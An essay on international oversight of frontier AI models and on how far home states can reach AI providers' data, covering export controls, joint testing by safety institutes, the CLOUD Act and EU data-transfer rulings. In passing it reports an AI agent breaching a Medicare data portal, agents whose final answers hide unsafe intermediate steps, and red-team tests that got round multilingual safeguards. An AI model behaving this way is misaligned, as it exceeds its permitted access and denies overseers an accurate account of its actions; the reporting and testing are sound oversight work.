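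Reiners also writes that American controls on frontier models "have only tightened" since Evian, which is too strong. The Commerce Department lifted the June controls two weeks after the summit, and the reversal on British testing became public two days before his article appeared. A fairer complaint would be that Washington tightened and loosened its controls as it saw fit, and that allies could not predict which it would do next.

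### Whether a government can hold itself to a promise

A government can usually take back a promise it has made. Chavez himself gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required leading AI developers to give officials the results of their safety tests. President Trump cancelled the order as soon as he returned to office, and in June 2026 he introduced a voluntary form of review. The powers to cut off an ally and to take its data rest mainly on permanent statutes, so a limit set only by an executive order or an export program would be far easier to remove than the powers themselves.

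His main answer is that Congress should eventually enact the limits. A later Congress could repeal them, but a president could not do so alone, and a court would have a statute to apply.

The June order suggests that a statute may not be enough. Lutnick invoked one with no visible sign that officials had met its conditions, such as public comment, and he lifted the controls before any court is known to have ruled. A law that allies could rely on would need to provide very fast review, or a right to keep the service during the review.

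Until Congress acts, Chavez relies on political consequences to deter the government from breaking its promise. He argues that an administration that abandoned its "ironclad" commitment to the Emirates without a compelling reason would lose trust, which is plausible for a promise so public. The consequences are worse if the injured partner can retaliate, as Europe could over SWIFT. In February Chavez suggested that countries which make part of the AI supply chain gain similar leverage, because everyone then has an interest in keeping the network running. The Netherlands has this leverage through ASML, but most countries that buy AI services have nothing comparable to withhold.

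A revocable promise from the United States would still have some value if revoking it took time. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. With three months' notice, a hospital could test another model, move its patient notes and retrain its staff. An ally might therefore be better off seeking a long notice period than a permanent guarantee, provided that officials could not skip the notice simply by declaring an emergency.

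## The view that AI oversight should be shared between states

Even with a long notice period, American officials alone would decide whether an American model was dangerous. Some governments want to share that decision. They propose that several states test the most capable models, compare results and agree on standards, perhaps with an international body to help check that developers meet them.

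Supporters of shared oversight start from the fact that AI accidents cross borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a developer lost control of a model entirely, the damage could reach countries that had no say in building or approving it. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told their prime minister in November that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, according to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026).

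A government that judges its own companies has a stake in the result. The United States taxes its AI developers, uses their models in its armed forces and does not want to fall behind China, so it has reasons to pass a model that others would question. It might also be too hard on a company it dislikes, as many observers suspected in June. Foreign testers have their own interests too, and a French official might want to find fault with a competitor of Mistral, the French developer. But shared oversight only requires testers whose interests differ, even if none of them is impartial. If American, British and Singaporean testers all reach the same finding, it is hard to attribute it to one country's trade policy.

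Several testers should also catch more flaws. If each institute has an even chance of missing a particular flaw, three working independently would all miss it only one time in eight. The gain shrinks if they use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same flaws. Common standards make results easier to compare, but they also make the institutes somewhat less independent.

These arguments support sharing the tests more strongly than sharing the decision. If a model can break into banks' computer systems by itself, someone may have to act within hours, and twenty governments are unlikely to agree that fast. The home state could keep the power to stop a release and still let other states check its reasons.

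Sharing the testing between states could make models easier to steal, since more people would have privileged access. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, said the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). This risk is a good reason to vet foreign testers and leave the weights with the developer, since testers can do much of their work by sending questions to the model. But Irving was describing a weakness in the companies' own security, which would exist even if only Americans did the testing.

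### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched the most widely backed version of this idea, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of eight EU member states signed, but the leaders of France and Italy did not. Neither the United States nor China was on the list, which remains open to new signatories.

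The signatories want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure countries in every region have access to trusted testing. They also ask United Nations members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models pass certain capability thresholds.

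The word "explore" doesn't commit anybody to much. The text also leaves open whether the institution would employ its own inspectors or rely on national testers. The signatories say that qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks. The larger gap is that they don't say what should happen when a company is willing to give access but its home government forbids it, which was roughly Britain's situation in September.

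The Paris Declaration of November, whose signatories cite the call, is more practical in some respects. According to the text on Government.nl, the signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. A country without a testing institute could then at least read and compare other countries' results.

The developers make a weaker promise, to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under that wording, a company that withheld a model at the US government's request would probably not break its promise. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

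### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Burnham said the standards should secure the transparency and access governments need to prepare, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

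*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) made the plan more specific. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under these, people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

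This offer may be the most useful part. Few states can test a frontier model, and without help most members of a shared regime would have to trust someone else's test results. Britain has already agreed with Norway to exchange testing methods and to look for ways their two initiatives can support each other. But the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations, and Britain cannot share its access to American models with other states because it holds that access only by agreement.

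Britain is also seeking an international deal before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids passing rules that other countries might contradict a year later. But it also weakens Burnham's bargaining position, because a British law that made independent testing a condition of sale would give developers a reason to cooperate whether or not the G20 agreed.

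The G20 has one advantage over the Finnish and Norwegian list because its members include both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either country can block an agreement. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both. In March, another Chatham House report (2026) found coordination "close to impossible" because the two countries put national advantage first, and it advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change their positions. The summer's incidents have led more countries to sign, but have not yet changed the position of the United States or China.

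Chan and Alden, who study international relations at the London School of Economics, describe two ways such efforts can fail. Rival regimes led by the G7 and China could set incompatible standards, or new institutions could prove hollow. Burnham could avoid such a split by keeping the compact vague enough for everyone to sign, but that would make a hollow compact more likely.

### The White House accord

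Hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump told the same Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". A week later, on 29 September, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors for this safety agreement. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

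*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

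There is a reasonable case for this approach. A developer knows its model better than any visiting official and can act on a fault the same day. Monitoring during training may also catch problems before a foreign institute would have anything to test. The administration also wants to avoid rules that would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

The accord does little for other governments because the auditors report to the board. It gives no government, including the American one, a right to see their findings. Each company also answers to a committee of its own directors, who have a duty to its shareholders. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that laws might eventually follow.

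Self-regulation and shared oversight could still work together. If the companies let their auditors send findings to allied testing institutes, foreign governments would learn a good deal without any new treaty or regulator.

### What states already do together

AI summit declarations have won broad support when they committed states to little. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a statement on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. China did not join the statement that ministers agreed in Seoul the following May. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. RUSI's *What Comes After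 the Paris AI Summit?* judged that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which again contained only voluntary measures. None of these texts gives a state the right to examine a model in another state.

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises research without recommending policies, which probably helps governments that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the facts. But its contributors do not test models themselves and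 must rely mostly on what companies, institutes and academics publish, so they cannot tell governments what an unreleased model can do.

On 21 November 2024, institutes from ten governments launched a network in San Francisco to work on testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists its founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

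In a first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They checked its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up facts that were not in a text it was given. Small differences in how each team set up the tests could change the scores. If two governments get different results for the same model, they need to know whether they have found a danger or merely used different settings.

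A larger exercise, led by Singapore, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. The testers tried to get the models to help with crimes, reveal private information and do other things they should refuse to do. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers had to correct some of the grades given by an AI model. An American institute testing only in English would have missed these weaker safeguards, which is good evidence that a variety of testers finds more problems. In a third exercise, the network tested agents on tasks involving fraud, data leaks and hacking. The testers learned that they had to read an agent's intermediate steps, because its final answer could hide unsafe behaviour.

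In the first two exercises, every model had published weights, so no government needed permission to take part. The members showed that they could agree on how to measure a model, but they did not test whether a developer's home state would let the nine other members examine a model before release. The United States and Britain jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, but no other members took part, and the companies had agreed to the tests.

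The members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", a word the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The members have since met in Seoul and written a guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. A purely technical network is easier for the Trump administration to stay in, but it is also badly placed to object when a member withholds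 a model.

### When one of three states licenses access

Suppose a developer in state A has built a new model and says nobody can make it write a working attack on a power station. State A requires anyone abroad to get a licence before examining the model. State B has a good testing institute. State C has none, but its power company plans to use the model. All three states have equal votes in an international oversight body.

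| A's answer | What B can verify | What C can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Consents | Whether the claim survives B's own attempts to break it, before release | Two sets of results, which it can compare |
| Delays | The same, but perhaps only after release, when B can warn users but not influence the launch | A's results first and B's later |
| Refuses | Nothing directly about the unreleased model | Only what A and the developer choose to publish |

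Even with consent, B needs a way to confirm that the developer releases the same version B tested. B may also need a copy with the filters switched off, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. A could also allow the tests but forbid B from publishing the results, in which case C would learn nothing new.

Delay is harder to challenge than refusal, because A can always say that its review will finish soon. Executive Order 14409, for instance, sets no deadline for admitting a foreign tester. B could wait weeks and then have only three days for work that takes three weeks.

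B and C can outvote A in the oversight body, but this does not give them access to A's model. They can also infer little from a refusal, because A may have reasons to refuse other than hiding a danger, such as fear of theft or a trade dispute. If everyone knew that A refused only when it had a danger to hide, any refusal would reveal one, and A would have to consent whenever its model was safe.

B's testers can do a fair amount without A's consent. Once the developer releases the model, they can buy access like anyone else and try to get round its safeguards. But by then users are already exposed, the developer can change the model between tests, and an order like the one in June would shut out B's testers along with every other foreigner. B will also never see a model that the developer keeps for internal use. This matters more as companies use their own models to build the next ones. According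 to Faisal, the AI Security Institute says they already do.

B can examine an open-weight model far more thoroughly than a closed one. It can retrain its own copy to remove the safeguards and repeat the tests as often as it likes. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, the results also give B a slightly out-of-date idea of what A's developers have.

B and C can require companies to report serious incidents on their territory, and by pooling the reports they may notice a pattern that neither would see alone. They can also check the developer's safety policies and test results for contradictions. They will have trouble telling whether a consistent account is true, although a jurisdiction with a large market can demand supporting documents as a condition of sale, as the EU does through its AI Office. These measures help C's power company with the model it already uses, but not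 with deciding whether to install the next one on launch day.

### How nuclear inspectors get in

Advocates of an international AI body often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. They declare what they have, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras.

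The inspected state still controls access. It can object to individual inspectors, and the agency has no police to force entry. But unlike State A in the example above, which makes a new decision about every model, the inspected state has consented in advance by treaty and does not get to decide again for each reactor.

States that refuse inspectors can also face penalties. The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, and the council can impose sanctions. Since 1992, the main exporters of nuclear technology have generally refused to supply states that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear material, although they made an exception for India in 2008. These penalties do not always work. North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected waste sites in 1993, and the board reported it to the council. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and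 tested a bomb in 2006. Still, its refusal to allow inspections it had agreed to warned other governments that something was wrong 13 years before the test.

Nuclear inspections would be hard to replicate for AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice when some is missing, but a developer can copy a model's weights without leaving a gap in any inventory. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections. The United States opens civilian sites voluntarily and excludes those with direct national security significance. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the states that have the most advanced models.

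The penalties would also be hard to apply. Nuclear exporters can withhold fuel from a customer that refuses inspection, but in AI the state most likely to refuse is the supplier. The United States could veto any Security Council measure against itself. Other states could bar an uninspected American model from their markets, but their own hospitals and companies would then lose access to it.

States could still borrow the idea of consent in advance. The United States might grant the British institute a standing licence to test any new model ten days after American reviewers received it, with a short list of exceptions. The United States could still refuse access, since nobody could force it to comply. But Britain would know when access was due, and a refusal outside the exceptions would be a much clearer warning than another delay.

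## Whether local hosting keeps data out of the home state's reach

A British tester who examines an American model leaves a record of the work on the developer's computers, as a hospital that uses the model leaves patient notes. Governments often try to protect such records by requiring providers to keep them on servers inside the country. In a dispute over a single email account, American judges ruled that storing data abroad kept it out of the US government's reach, but that ruling held for less than two years.

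### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for an email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account details it held in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were stored in a data centre that its subsidiary ran in Dublin. The Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016) describes a program that let staff at some American offices collect data from any of the company's servers, so Microsoft could have retrieved the emails without sending anyone to Ireland.

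The two sides disagreed about whether the order worked like a search warrant or a subpoena. A search warrant traditionally lets officers search a particular place, and an American warrant has no force in Ireland. A subpoena orders someone to produce documents under their control, and American courts had long enforced subpoenas for papers kept abroad. Congress had called this kind of order a warrant, but Microsoft's own staff would do the searching, as they would under a subpoena. The magistrate judge treated it like a subpoena, and Microsoft appealed.

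The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. The judges applied the presumption that federal statutes apply only within the United States and found nothing in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to overcome it. They also thought Congress meant the word "warrant" to carry its usual territorial limits.

That did not settle the case, because Microsoft would have handed over the emails in the United States. The judges therefore had to decide what the statute was mainly about. If it was about disclosure, the relevant conduct would take place in the United States. They concluded that it was about the privacy of users' messages, and that Microsoft would invade that privacy in Dublin, where it would seize the emails on the government's behalf.

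The court also distinguished its 1983 decision in *Marc Rich*, which had made a Swiss commodities trader produce business records from abroad. It noted that those records belonged to the trader, whereas Microsoft was storing a customer's emails.

Under the ruling, a trafficker in New Jersey could have put his emails beyond an American warrant by claiming to live in Ireland, because Microsoft moved accounts to Dublin based on the country users entered at sign-up and did not check it. The judges accepted that the ruling would burden investigators but noted that the United States had a mutual legal assistance treaty with every EU member. Under such a treaty, investigators can ask the Irish government to obtain the emails under Irish law. In January 2017 the Second Circuit (2017) declined to rehear the case, with four judges dissenting.

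The Supreme Court took the case but never ruled on its merits. Local hosting had worked as a defence only because Congress had not legislated against it, which Congress did on 23 March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. The government promptly obtained a new warrant for the same emails. That April, in *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*, the Court held that the case was moot and vacated the Second Circuit's judgment.

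### What counts as control

As Swire explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), now that the location of data no longer decides whether the home state can reach it, much depends on what "control" means, and American courts define it differently. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. In a sovereign cloud, a contract that forbids the American parent to open its subsidiary's files might satisfy a judge who applies the first test, but a judge who applies the second would ask whether the parent could open them anyway, for example because it has the passwords.

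A company also has to be within an American court's jurisdiction before any of this applies. The Justice Department says the Constitution strictly limits that jurisdiction. Appleton (2026), in *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, doubts that the limits are so strict, because American courts can consider all of a foreign company's dealings with the United States together, including its customers, investors and subsidiaries there.

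Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, investigators still need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to get the contents of messages. For some contents, they can instead use a lesser court order or a subpoena if they notify the customer, though they may delay the notice. They can get a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment with a subpoena, without notifying the customer. According to CMS, prosecutors also need approval from the Justice Department's international office before they seek data held abroad.

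### A narrow way to object

The CLOUD Act gave providers a new right to ask a court to cancel or change a demand for content that conflicts with foreign law. The provider must file within 14 days and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government must have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and its own law must give providers similar rights. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024, but the EU does not have one.

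If the provider files in time, the court considers comity, the respect that one country's courts owe to another country's laws. The judge weighs the investigation against the foreign government's interests, and also considers the customer's ties to the United States, the penalties the provider might face, and whether investigators could get the data another way. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to hand it over. If the demand is for messages belonging to a national or resident of the foreign country, the provider may also tell that country's government about it, even if a court has ordered the provider to keep it secret.

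A provider holding a British hospital's records could use this procedure if the British government met both conditions. A provider holding a French hospital's records could not, and would have to rely on the older comity doctrine developed by judges, which the CLOUD Act expressly preserves. CMS thinks that doctrine might excuse a provider that acts in good faith and faces severe penalties abroad, though it knows of no cloud company that has had to test this in court. Appleton is more pessimistic and cites the Bank of Nova Scotia cases of the 1980s, in which American courts enforced subpoenas against a Canadian bank and fined it even though compliance would have broken foreign law.

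The agreements mainly let foreign investigators send orders directly to American companies. American law ordinarily stops providers from giving the contents of messages to foreign police, who have to request them through a treaty. British investigators can now bypass that process, as long as their orders do not target Americans or people in the United States. According to Appleton, the Justice Department said in 2024 that Britain had made more than 20,000 such requests in two years, overwhelmingly to intercept communications and seldom to obtain stored data.

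Appleton wants Canada to suspend its own negotiations for an agreement, because under one, requests would no longer pass through Canadian authorities and the people affected would gain no rights. These are serious drawbacks. But American authorities can demand Canadians' data from any provider under their jurisdiction with or without an agreement, and only an agreement would give those providers the statutory ground for objecting.

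### Article 48 and the provider's dilemma

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But a CLOUD Act warrant served directly on a company bypasses the treaty.

If an American court orders a cloud company to produce a Lyon patient's records from a server in Frankfurt, the company may be unable to keep its promise to obey both American and European law. European regulators could fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for complying, and the American court could hold it in contempt for refusing.

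The conflict is not always this complete. Article 48 leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, including important reasons of public interest recognised in European or national law. In 2017 the European Commission told the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that treaties should be preferred, but that a company might sometimes be able to rely on one of those grounds. European data protection authorities read the grounds narrowly. A company could perhaps defend handing over evidence of an imminent attack, but would find it harder to defend handing over data for a routine fraud inquiry.

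Article 48 of the GDPR covers only data about identifiable people. For other data, such as a ministry's building plans or a factory's designs, the EU's Data Act has since September 2025 required cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law.

These rules help a provider more in an American court if European regulators enforce them. A judge weighing comity considers how likely the provider is to be penalized abroad, so each disclosure that regulators leave unpunished weakens the next provider's argument.

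### OVH and the other governments that reach abroad

A Canadian judge used much the same reasoning against OVH. In an April 2024 order naming both OVH's Canadian subsidiary and its French parent, Canadian police sought subscriber details and metadata, but not message contents, for four internet addresses in a national security investigation. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, OVH had already preserved the data, and France offered "accelerated processing" if Canada would use the treaty between the two countries. The police insisted on direct disclosure. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* puts the French penalties for disclosing data outside official treaties at up to €90,000 and six months in prison.

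privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), written by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, sets out why the court sided with the police. It found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, because OVH had data centres there and its website described a single global business. It accepted that French law forbade the disclosure but saw no real risk of prosecution, since France had rarely enforced that law. It also treated the treaty as one option among several.

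The lawyer objects that the idea of a virtual presence comes from a case about Craigslist, which had already agreed to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVH's parent refused. A subsidiary does not control its parent, though the parent may control it. The court also relied on the subsidiary's earlier help with an address in Germany, but the lawyer sees that help as evidence of cooperation, not control. If helping the police once can be used to prove control in every later case, a careful subsidiary will stop helping.

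OVHcloud (2026) announced on 31 July that Canada had brought criminal charges against both companies for failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice, and that they would contest the charges. It also said that France could process a treaty request within weeks, so Canada could probably have obtained the data long ago. Canada's persistence suggests that it cares about establishing its power to issue such orders as well as about the four addresses.

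Other democracies have passed laws with similar powers. CMS cites a British act of 2019 that lets courts order people outside the country to produce electronic data. The EU's e-evidence rules, which apply from 18 August 2026, let investigators in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it. Companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative there to receive these orders. A provider can object that an order conflicts with any other country's law, whether or not that country has an agreement with the EU, which makes the European rules fairer to providers than the American version.

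China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies seek data. The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. In serious cases, violators can be fined up to five million yuan and lose their business licence.

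Chinese officials say they do not ask companies to hand over data from abroad in breach of local law. But the intelligence law contains no such exception, and a company that received a secret request would have few ways to contest it. If a hospital in Lyon uses DeepSeek's own app, its questions go to servers in China, according to the company's privacy policy. If the hospital instead runs a copy of DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own computers, it does not have to send the company anything.

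### Prompts, logs, customised models and test records

The American statute dates from 1986, but it seems to cover both a doctor's question to a chatbot and the model's answer. It applies to messages that a customer sends to a remote computing service and to content created "by means of computer processing" of those messages.

However, the protection for such content applies only if the provider holds it solely to supply storage or processing and has no permission to access it for other services. AI companies do not always meet this condition. If a company's terms let it train new models on its users' conversations, the government could argue that those conversations fall outside this part of the statute and that it needs something less than a warrant to get them. The Constitution might still require a warrant for an American's messages, but it gives foreigners abroad little protection. The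 hospital in Lyon should therefore care whether its contract forbids training on its data, even if it would not otherwise object to the training.

What a home state can reach also depends on how long the provider stores data. Many AI companies keep prompts and answers for several weeks to look for misuse. Investigators can require a provider to preserve what it already has for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court order. Civil suits can also extend storage. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The order did not affect customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing, because OpenAI had no logs of their conversations to keep.

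A customised model can also contain private information. If the hospital has a provider train a model further on its patient notes, the model may reproduce passages from them, and someone who obtained its weights could extract information about patients without seeing the original files. The CLOUD Act covers any "information pertaining to a customer" that the provider controls, which could well include a customised model on its servers. Documents that the hospital uploads for the model to consult are more exposed, because they can be read directly.

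When Britain's AI Security Institute tests a model by attacking it through the developer's interface, it can keep its notes and conclusions in London, but it must send its prompts to the developer. The developer's logs may then show which attacks the testers tried, which ones worked and which dangers worry the British government most.

The Stored Communications Act may not protect these logs. Appleton quotes its definition of a remote computing service, which covers services offered "to the public", and private access for a government tester is arguably not offered to the public. An ordinary subpoena might then be enough, and *Marc Rich* suggests that a developer would have to produce its own reports about the tests wherever in the world it kept them. An American criminal investigation of British testers is improbable, but American officials could also ask the developer for the records, and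 its agreement with the institute might be the only thing preventing it from handing them over.

The surest way for the institute to keep its test records from the United States would be to run the model on its own computers. But the developer would then have to send the model's weights to Britain, which might require an American export licence.

### What encryption protects

Customer-held keys work well for files that a service only stores. CMS notes that the CLOUD Act does not require providers to decrypt data or to be able to decrypt it, so an order for the hospital's stored records would produce only encrypted files.

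A language model converts the words of a prompt into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, so it normally needs the unencrypted text. The hospital can encrypt a patient note on its way to the model, but the service has to decrypt the note before the model can summarise it. Someone who controls the machine at that moment can copy the note or the summary. There are ways to compute on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for the largest models.

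Confidential computing is a partial solution. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that stays inside the chip. The hospital's software requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running there. If it is the expected program, the software encrypts the prompt so that only that program can decrypt it, then sends it. The model processes the prompt inside the sealed area and returns an encrypted answer. An administrator who logs in to the machine should see only encrypted memory, so the provider has no readable text to give to a court.

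Chavez says the technique is closing the gap for answering prompts but is not yet a complete solution, especially for large-scale training. It generally doesn't hide metadata, so the provider still knows that an account at a cancer clinic sent 400 long prompts on Tuesday night. The hospital also has to trust whoever wrote the program. If the program saves a copy of each prompt, the sealed area will protect the copying too, and few hospitals could check the code or every update to it.

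The hardware is another weakness. The customer relies on the chip maker's signature, and the main makers are American. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server, such as the data centre's operator, could defeat the protections of Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment connected to the memory. A court order to disclose existing records would not normally oblige the operator to attack its own machines, but an intelligence agency might find the weakness useful.

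A government can also object to the encryption itself, as Britain's did with Apple. Apple offered an optional setting that let customers alone hold the keys to most of their iCloud backups. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave the company a secret notice under the Investigatory Powers Act, demanding a way to read these backups anywhere in the world. The next month Apple withdrew the setting in Britain instead of building that access, and it challenged the notice before a tribunal.

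The American government took Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new notice limited to British users. The law bars companies from confirming that they have received such notices. The affair shows that customer-held keys protect data only where the law allows a provider to offer them, and that a host state worried about American access may weaken its own citizens' best defence against it.

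### How often providers disclose

In June 2025 the French Senate asked a senior Microsoft France executive, who was under oath, to guarantee that French government data in the company's cloud would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. Appleton quotes the executive's answer as "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it). The executive described the law honestly but did not say how often such disclosures happen.

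CMS argues that American authorities rarely obtain business data stored abroad. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 requests from law enforcement agencies worldwide for the data of its business cloud customers. It gave American authorities content from five business customers that were based, and had their data stored, outside the United States. None of the five was in the EU or the European Free Trade Association. Amazon reports that it has not given the American government any business or government content stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020.

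More recent figures are a little less reassuring. According to Chavez, Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 shows that it disclosed content from a European business customer, so nobody can now say that this never happens. One customer is a tiny fraction of Microsoft's business in Europe, and a hospital choosing where to keep its canteen accounts could sensibly ignore the risk.

These counts cover only the content of business and government accounts. They exclude, for example, a patient note that a doctor pastes into a personal chatbot account, as well as records of who used a service and when. They also describe cloud services in general and do not show how often investigators obtained prompts or model outputs. The totals include sealed orders but do not describe them, and a customer may never learn that one of them covered its data.

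National security demands are the largest gap in providers' reports. American law lets companies disclose them only after a delay and in broad ranges. A company may have to report "0 to 499" whether it received no demands or 400. The reports also exclude what intelligence agencies collect without the companies' help. The low figures are therefore decent evidence about ordinary criminal investigations but very weak evidence about surveillance under Section 702.

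An average also hides differences between customers. American intelligence agencies probably have no interest in a hospital's patient notes, but they may well be interested in a trade ministry preparing for talks with Washington, or in the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor the United States has sanctioned. If an agency demanded the ministry's or the court's prompts from an AI provider, the public might see only a range that begins at zero.

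## Whether promises by the home state last

Surveillance is also the subject on which the United States has been making promises to foreigners the longest. Since 2000 it has given the EU three sets of assurances about Europeans' personal data. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangements built on the first two, and an appeal against the third is now pending before the court.

European law is the reason for these promises. The Court of Justice allows an adequacy decision only for a country whose data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without one, companies have to transfer data by clumsier methods, mainly standard contractual clauses, a model contract between the European exporter and the foreign recipient. In *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Max Noll calls the EU's default posture one of mistrust. American companies therefore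 want their government to make promises that will satisfy the Court.

### Safe Harbour, Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework

| Arrangement | What Washington promised | Legal form | What the EU courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour, 2000–2015 | To enforce privacy principles that companies adopted voluntarily, with an exception for national security | Commerce Department principles and officials' letters | Annulled in *Schrems I*: the Commission had found no limits on surveillance and no remedy for Europeans |
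| Privacy Shield, 2016–2020 | To keep surveillance "as tailored as feasible" and appoint an ombudsperson for complaints | A presidential directive and officials' letters | Annulled in *Schrems II*: surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and redress was ineffective |
| Data Privacy Framework, 2023 onwards | To collect only what is necessary and proportionate, and let a review court give agencies binding orders | An executive order and a Justice Department regulation | Upheld by the General Court in 2025; appeal pending |

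Safe Harbour contained almost no promises about surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American data collection in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country that did not protect it. An Irish court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. The judges held that a law giving officials general access to the content of people's messages violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that a law giving people no legal remedy violates the essence of the right to judicial protection.

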